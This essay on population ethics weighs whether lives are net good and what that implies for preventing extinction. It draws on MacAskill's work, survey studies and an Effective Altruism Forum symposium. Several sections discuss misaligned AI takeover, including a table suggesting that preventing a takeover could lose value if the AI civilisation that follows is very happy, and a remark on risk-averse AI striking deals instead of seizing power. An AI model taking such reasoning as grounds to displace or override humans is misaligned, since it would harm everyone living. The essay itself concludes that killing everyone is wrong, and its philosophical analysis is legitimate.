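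Defenders of adding up wellbeing across people can reply that people routinely trade off one person's good against another's. Anyone who drives for fun exposes strangers to a small risk of terrible injury, and few people think this is wrong. A complete ban on such trade-offs would rule out much of ordinary life. But most people whom drivers put at risk also benefit from cars, while someone born into a life of misery does not similarly benefit from other people's happiness.

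### What the public thinks

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how ordinary people weigh happiness against suffering. In one, participants imagined a world where everyone was either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. On average, they said about 76 percent of the population would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants considered lives that mixed both feelings, and said people would have to be happy about 75 percent of the time. Participants seemed to treat trade-offs between people much like trade-offs within a life.

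The researchers then used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with mild feelings at −1 and +1. In another experiment, they told participants that the happy and unhappy feelings were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The last column of the table gives the share at which each world would be neutral on the total view.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy | Total view |
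|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 50% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 99% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 50% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1% |
| Mild, equal intensity | Mild, equal intensity | 62% | 50% |

In most cases participants asked for more happy people than the total view does, but when happiness was mild and suffering extreme, they asked for fewer. In a population of 100 split according to their answer, the 82 happy people would have a total wellbeing of +82 and the 18 suffering people a total of −1,800. It is hard to believe that participants had grasped how much worse −100 is than −1, so their answers don't give a reliable weight for suffering. Not all participants gave suffering extra weight, either. In the equal-intensity experiment, 37 percent answered 50 or 51 percent, which is what the total view recommends.

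MacAskill cites a different experiment from the same research, in which Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral wellbeing. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no change, they rated the world 5.06 after adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 after adding an extremely unhappy one. The two ratings are about equally far from 4, and MacAskill takes this as evidence that people think creating a happy person is as good as creating an unhappy person is bad.

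Vinding replies that the research as a whole supports the opposite conclusion, since participants usually wanted considerably more happiness than suffering. He also cites a pilot in which the researchers asked 172 people to imagine a button that would create a world containing ten suffering people, and asked how many happy people the world would also have to contain before they would push it. The median answer was a hundred happy people for each suffering one.

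MacAskill's estimate of nine good lives for every bad one meets the standard in every row of the table, but it is far below a hundred to one. One of the researchers attributes such extreme results to the wording, particularly the button, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from any single study. In another pilot, asking for a multiple instead of a percentage raised the median from between three and four to 8.5.

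Each of them describes his chosen result correctly. Vinding's is more relevant to whether human lives are good overall, because that question concerns a mixed population, not one extra person. But neither should rely heavily on public opinion here. Caviola and colleagues also found that participants preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average, a judgement that few moral philosophers would defend.

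### Animals

The discussion so far concerns only humans. Browning and Veit (2025) note that MacAskill's book gives animals one subsection of one chapter, but what he says there matters a great deal to whether the world as a whole is good. *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, an article about the book in the magazine Reason, reports his figures. People kill 79 billion land animals for food each year. About 25 billion chickens, 100 billion farmed fish, and several billion cows, sheep and pigs are alive at any one time, or roughly sixteen farmed animals per person.

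MacAskill considers the wellbeing of farmed land animals decisively negative. In the end notes to What We Owe The Future, he mentions a rare dissenter, Bailey Norwood, who thinks most chickens raised for meat have positive wellbeing, though Norwood's co-author disagrees.

To compare animals with people, MacAskill weights each creature by its number of neurons, as a rough proxy for how well or badly its life can go. A human has about 80 billion neurons and a chicken 200 million, so one person counts as much as 400 chickens. On this weighting, humans outweigh all farmed animals by thirty to one. The total wellbeing of humans and farmed animals would then be negative only if farmed animals were, on average, more than thirty times as far below neutral as humans are above it. That could happen if the average human life were only slightly good, for example if humans averaged +0.1 and farmed animals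 −4.

Weighting animals by neuron count favours MacAskill's conclusion about farming, but nobody has shown that a chicken's pain matters one four-hundredth as much as a person's. MacAskill also leaves out invertebrates, and he acknowledges in his end notes that including them on a simple neuron count would direct all our attention to nematodes, which are tiny worms.

Wild fish are a bigger problem for any claim about the whole world. By MacAskill's weighting they outweigh humans by seventeen to one, so even slightly negative lives for fish could cancel out much better lives for people. He thinks it is unclear whether wild animals have positive wellbeing, but plausible that their wellbeing is negative on average. In that case, he writes, the growth of humanity has been good from the wild animals' point of view, since it has probably reduced their numbers. His critical level, which he thinks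 most wild animals fall below, makes the overall assessment even worse.

Mogensen explains why so many wild lives may be bad. A cod can produce a million or more young, almost all of which die early and often painfully. But these lives are very short and the animals may be barely conscious, so each life may be only slightly below neutral. Whether together they outweigh the good in human lives then depends on a claim in his argument about torture. If enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones, the hundreds of trillions of bristlemouths, a small deep-sea fish, might be enough. But the world could be good on balance, however many fish there are, if the best human lives are too good to be outweighed in this way.

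## What the argument implies for preventing extinction, including by AI

The value of preventing extinction is the reduction in its probability multiplied by the difference between the expected value of the future if humanity survives and the value of whatever would follow extinction. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If survival has an expected value of 50 and an empty world has a value of 0, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5. If survival has an expected value of −50, the same reduction is worth −0.5. As *The Future Might Not Be So Great* points out, people who prioritize reducing extinction risk are assuming that the expected value of survival is highly positive.

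### What present lives reveal about future ones

MacAskill's surveys cover people alive today, who may be a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live. He told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that there could be millions, billions or trillions of future people for each person now alive if humanity far outlasts a typical mammal species. Many of those future people may be digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. We can't learn from surveys of humans how such a mind would feel about its life, especially if its makers chose what it wants and ran a million copies of it.

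The surveys still provide evidence that many people have good lives now. This removes one reason to expect bad lives for as long as there are humans, namely that humans can't be genuinely happy. It doesn't show that good lives will be typical in a society with very different technology and perhaps different kinds of mind.

### MacAskill's reasons for optimism

MacAskill adds two reasons to expect a good future. One is that people's lives have improved since the Industrial Revolution as their incomes have risen. Economists have argued about this link since 1974, when Richard Easterlin observed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans on average had not become happier as the country grew richer, perhaps because people judge their incomes against their neighbours'. In 2008, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used data from many more countries to show that people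 in richer countries are clearly more satisfied, and that satisfaction tends to rise with economic growth, although the United States was an exception. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied in 2020 that the link between growth and satisfaction disappears once researchers separate long-run trends from booms and recessions.

In the end notes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill cites both sides of the dispute over whether economic growth makes people happier. He also mentions a study in which traditional, semi-nomadic Himba herders reported more satisfaction than a matched group in Britain. But he only needs the future to be at least as good as the present, which is compatible with Easterlin's claim that growth leaves happiness roughly unchanged. A bigger problem is that rising incomes help the people who have the money. Growth has been terrible for farmed animals, and it might do nothing for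 digital minds that work without pay.

MacAskill answers that there will be few such victims in the long run. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he distinguished agents, who reason and make plans, from patients, who are conscious but cannot control their circumstances. He expects most beings in the distant future to be agents, who want good lives and can act to get them. This is plausible for free people, but slaves also reason and make plans, and a digital mind could be cleverer than its owner and still have no say in how its owner treats it.

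MacAskill's other reason for optimism is that some people pursue good things because they are good, while hardly anyone pursues bad things because they are bad. It is easy to imagine humanity reaching a very good future by getting through the main dangers, thinking carefully about what is valuable and then producing it, but much harder to imagine everyone agreeing to build the worst possible world. In the book, he accepts that the worst world would be worse than the best world would be good, but he thinks the best is so much more likely that the future is probably good in expectation. He told 80,000 Hours that the arguments from past trends and from motives are both fairly weak evidence.

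People can do enormous harm without wanting to. US slaughterhouses scalded 440,000 chickens alive in 2019, according to official records that MacAskill cites in his end notes. The suffering was presumably a side effect of people wanting cheap meat. A future society could treat digital minds similarly if it found them useful and did not notice or care that they could suffer. Comparing only the best and worst futures leaves out the many in between, where nobody is aiming at either extreme and side effects could determine whether total wellbeing is positive.

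Cruel people can also gain power, as MacAskill acknowledges, drawing on a 2020 essay about malevolent leaders by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann. Sadists may be rare in the population but more common among dictators, since ruthlessness can help someone win a struggle for power. Every tyrant so far has eventually died, but artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can, could let a tyrant's values last long after the tyrant's death. MacAskill suggests in What We Owe The Future that it could make a society's values permanent.

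Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be bad. Roger Crisp, whom MacAskill cites, suggested in a 2021 essay that people may think extinction would be terrible partly because they fail to grasp how awful extreme agony is. He claimed only that extinction might be good, and that the question deserves much more attention. Showing that the average person is doing well does not answer Crisp, because he is worried about those who are doing worst.

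MacAskill told 80,000 Hours about another doubt, raised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought the Holocaust and similar injustices were so bad that humanity had lost its claim to continue. MacAskill finds it plausible that things other than wellbeing, such as knowledge and complexity, make the world better, and he cannot think of an opposite of complexity that would make it worse. This would count in favour of survival. But he admits that weighing such goods against atrocities comes down to "throwing intuitions around", and he is sceptical that these goods have value apart from their effects on wellbeing.

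### How a small chance of a terrible future affects the total

Suppose that humanity survives and there are three ways things could go.

| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 60% | +100 | +60 |
| Slightly good | 35% | +5 | +1.75 |
| Very bad | 5% | −100 | −5 |

The expected value is +56.75, so survival looks well worth securing. If the bad future consists entirely of suffering and the other two contain none, weighting suffering more heavily changes only the last row. The total is then 61.75 minus five times the weight on suffering, which is negative if the weight exceeds about 12.

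In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with the philosopher Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) estimates the weight at around four to ten. The expected value is then +41.75 at a weight of four and +11.75 at a weight of ten. But a good future would probably contain some suffering too. If the very good future consists of 120 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, its unweighted value is still +100, but the expected value turns negative above a weight of about 4.3, near the bottom of MacAskill's range.

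The probabilities matter just as much. In the original example, moving five percentage points of probability from the very good future to the very bad one lowers the expected value only from +56.75 to +46.75 if happiness and suffering count equally. If suffering counts ten times as much, the same shift lowers it from +11.75 to −43.25. Nobody can estimate the chance of a terrible future to within five percentage points, and surveys of people alive today don't help.

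### What would follow human extinction

The calculation also depends on the value of a world without humans. This was a central issue in a March 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can. The debate was about whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the futures in which we survive. Tremlett (2025) hosted a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, between five invited participants and the forum's readers.

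MacAskill distinguished human extinction, which leaves no humans or descendants of humans, from total extinction, which leaves no intelligent life from Earth. If a pandemic killed all humans, another species might one day build a civilisation. Mogensen, another participant, doubted this, because evolution may be very unlikely to produce anything like human technological culture again. Wild animals would probably survive, however. If their lives are bad on balance and humans would have kept their numbers down, a world without humans would be worse than an empty one, and preventing human extinction would be more valuable as a result.

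Other civilisations in space could have the opposite effect. Maxime Riché, a reader who joined the discussion, argued that aliens would eventually use most of the resources humanity left behind. If they used them about as well as we would, much less would be lost. MacAskill thought this could reduce the value of preventing total extinction by at most a factor of ten.

AI makes the comparison harder, because an AI that killed or displaced humanity might carry on a civilisation of its own. If the expected value of human survival is still +56.75, with suffering and happiness counting equally, the gain from preventing an AI takeover depends on what the AI would build.

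| What follows the takeover | Value | Gain from preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that feel nothing | 0 | +56.75 |
| A fairly happy AI civilisation | +40 | +16.75 |
| A very happy AI civilisation | +70 | −13.25 |
| An AI civilisation with more suffering than happiness | −30 | +86.75 |

Much therefore depends on whether the AI systems would be conscious. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill put the chance that many conscious AIs would exist after a takeover at 80 percent or more. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, thought they would probably not be conscious, since they share none of our biology or evolutionary history. David Manheim, one of the readers, added that unconscious systems may be simpler to build and more useful.

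Moorhouse replied to Colbourn with the example of octopuses, which seem to be conscious although their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either consciousness evolved more than once, or a very basic nervous system is enough for it. This is a good answer to the claim that consciousness requires a history like ours. But octopuses have nerve cells, so the example doesn't show that a computer could be conscious. Even if AI systems are conscious, their lives could be good or bad.

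### MacAskill's changing treatment of AI takeover

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill treats an AI takeover mainly as a question of whose values will guide civilisation, since civilisation could continue under AI control. He told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that the AI systems might be benevolent and work with humans to build a flourishing society. Or they might care about things that are alien to us and have no moral value, which would result in an "indefinite loss of value".

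In *Better Futures*, MacAskill groups human extinction with takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what its makers intended) and gives both futures a value of roughly zero. That value is hard to reconcile with his view that a takeover would probably leave many conscious AIs, unless their lives would be close to neutral, or worth very little compared with the best futures humanity could reach. The zero is better understood as a simplification that lets him compare two broad kinds of work.

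In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that one reason to care about the character companies give their AI models is that it could make the world after an AI takeover better or worse, because a misaligned AI could have any of a wide range of goals. He said companies could also try to make AI systems risk-averse, so that a misaligned one would be more likely to make a deal with humans than to gamble on seizing power. But he thinks AI character matters most if the AI does what its makers intended.

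### Surviving and flourishing

By 2025, MacAskill had come to think that improving the futures in which we survive may matter more than making survival more likely. *Better Futures* makes the case using two quantities. Surviving is the probability that we avoid a future with almost no value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do avoid one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99 percent of the possibilities.

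MacAskill thinks the chance of survival this century is above 80 percent, but that a surviving civilisation will on average achieve less than 10 percent of the value it could. Suppose the figures are exactly 80 and 10 percent. Making survival certain would gain 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80 percent of 90 percent, or 72 percent.

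| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 1 |

The first two rows use MacAskill's figures. The third shows what happens if a good future is easier to reach. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill described a peaceful and prosperous society that stays in our solar system and lasts for five billion years. If value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, this society has almost no value compared with one that fills about 10²² star systems. MacAskill finds this hard to believe. He thinks it would be wrong to give up a guarantee of the smaller society for a 10 percent chance of one twenty times the size and a 90 percent chance of extinction, even though the gamble has twice the expected value on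 that view. If value instead has an upper limit, he thinks the smaller society would be more than halfway to that limit. Flourishing could then be far higher than 10 percent, and survival would matter relatively more.

The last row applies to people who think extinction is very likely. Colbourn estimated that, without a global ban on developing superintelligence, there is about a 90 percent chance that misaligned AI will wipe out life on Earth this century. At that probability, the two problems would be equally large even if he accepted MacAskill's estimate of flourishing. He also thought extinction would probably come before work on improving the long-run future could produce results.

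MacAskill adds that the worlds we save from extinction may be worse than average. A civilisation that comes close to destroying itself is more likely to be badly coordinated or led, and it may stay that way. This weakens the case for preventing extinction even if most surviving civilisations would do well.

MacAskill also thinks few people work on improving the long-run future, whereas nearly everyone wants to survive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. He calculates that, by that standard, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that kills all of them. In the symposium, Tremlett objected that departments use the figure to choose between small safety investments, so it can't be scaled up to the end of the world. The objection seems right about the trillion dollars, but voters are still far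 more likely to demand protection from a pandemic than to care how their distant descendants use other star systems, so MacAskill's comparison still holds.

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against him is that the work is difficult. Mogensen pressed this point in the debate, saying that extinction is permanent but efforts to improve a society's values may have no lasting effect. MacAskill replied that some set of values or institutions is more likely to become permanent this century than humanity is to go extinct. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. MacAskill has written that members of Forethought, the research organisation where he works, also disagree about whether the better futures perspective is "totally off-base".

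His newer position depends less on the claim that most people's lives are above neutral. If the future is likely to be bad, preventing extinction does harm, but improving the future becomes more urgent. One participant in the debate's *Discussion Thread* wrote that the expected value of the future could be very bad if people treat digital minds the way they now treat livestock. Someone who shares that fear can still support MacAskill's work on the rights of digital minds.

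### Whether creating future people is good

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher in Tremlett's symposium, questioned the value of survival on different grounds. He accepts the Asymmetry, according to which creating happy people is neutral. Preventing extinction would save billions of people alive today, but vastly more people could live later if humanity survives. He would therefore rather make sure that future people's lives go well than that those people exist.

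Mogensen replied with four outcomes involving four possible people. Each number is a person's level of wellbeing, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Carl | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B and C seem equally good, because each has one person at 5 and two at 2. C and D contain the same people and the same total wellbeing, so anyone who adds up wellbeing within a fixed population should think D is at least as good as C, and therefore at least as good as B. (Mogensen calls D better than C, but the argument only needs them to be equally good.) If B is better than A, then D must be better than A too. But D differs from A only by adding Carl, who is happy, and St Jules thinks that adding a happy person doesn't make things better. He would therefore have to deny that B is better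 than A, even though B spares Bob a bad life and gives two other people good ones.

Mogensen finds that absurd. St Jules agreed that the example was compelling, but he took it as a reason to doubt that outcomes have a single ranking from best to worst. Giving up that ranking is a major concession, although someone who thinks things can only be better or worse from a particular point of view could accept it. It also makes the expected value of survival hard to define, since calculating that value requires the ranking.

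### Reasons that do not depend on the argument

If an AI killed everyone, about eight billion people would die, most of whom want to go on living. Killing them would be wrong even if their average wellbeing were slightly below neutral, because someone who rates their life at 3 out of 10 has the same right not to be killed as someone who rates theirs at 9. It would still be wrong if a happier civilisation took their place, because that civilisation's happiness would not compensate the people who were killed.

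People who disagree about much else in this debate can agree that killing everyone would be bad. Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, but he wants humanity to end by people choosing not to have children, not by killing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online companion to their book on superintelligence, say that humanity should one day build minds greater than its own, but they still call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". Tyler John, a philosopher in Tremlett's symposium, expects a surviving civilisation to achieve only about a millionth of the value it could, and thinks improving the future is worth far more than preventing extinction. In practice he spends more on preventing extinction, partly because he would prefer not to die in his thirties.

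These reasons are enough to justify a great deal of work. Lowering the risk of an AI killing everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million people on average, without counting later generations. In the end notes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill cites rough calculations suggesting that some efforts to prevent permanent catastrophes may be unusually cost-effective, even compared with health care in rich countries. The same reasons have less force if AI displaces humanity peacefully, for example if people live comfortably under AI control and gradually stop having children. Nobody would die early, so the case against this outcome would depend more on people's wish to govern themselves and on how the human future compares with the AI one.

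The neutral point still matters to anyone who measures the harm of death by the wellbeing it takes away. Some economists use the WELLBY, which is one point on a 0 to 10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year. The wellbeing lost when someone dies is the number of years they would have lived, multiplied by their wellbeing level minus the neutral point. For a woman who would have lived another 30 years at a level of 7, the loss is 60 WELLBYs if neutral is at 5, and 150 if it is at 2. For a man who would have lived another 30 years at 4, the loss is 60 if neutral is at 2, but −30 if it is at 5, which means his death counts as a gain.

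The choice of neutral point matters even more when all of humanity is at stake. World life satisfaction averages 5.3, so each year of life lost means an average loss of 3.3 WELLBYs if neutral is at 2, and 0.3 if it is at 5. The pilot survey on where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance put neutral at 5.30. On that figure, the deaths of everyone on Earth would result in almost no loss of WELLBYs. Hardly anyone would accept this, which suggests that the formula leaves out much of what makes killing people wrong.
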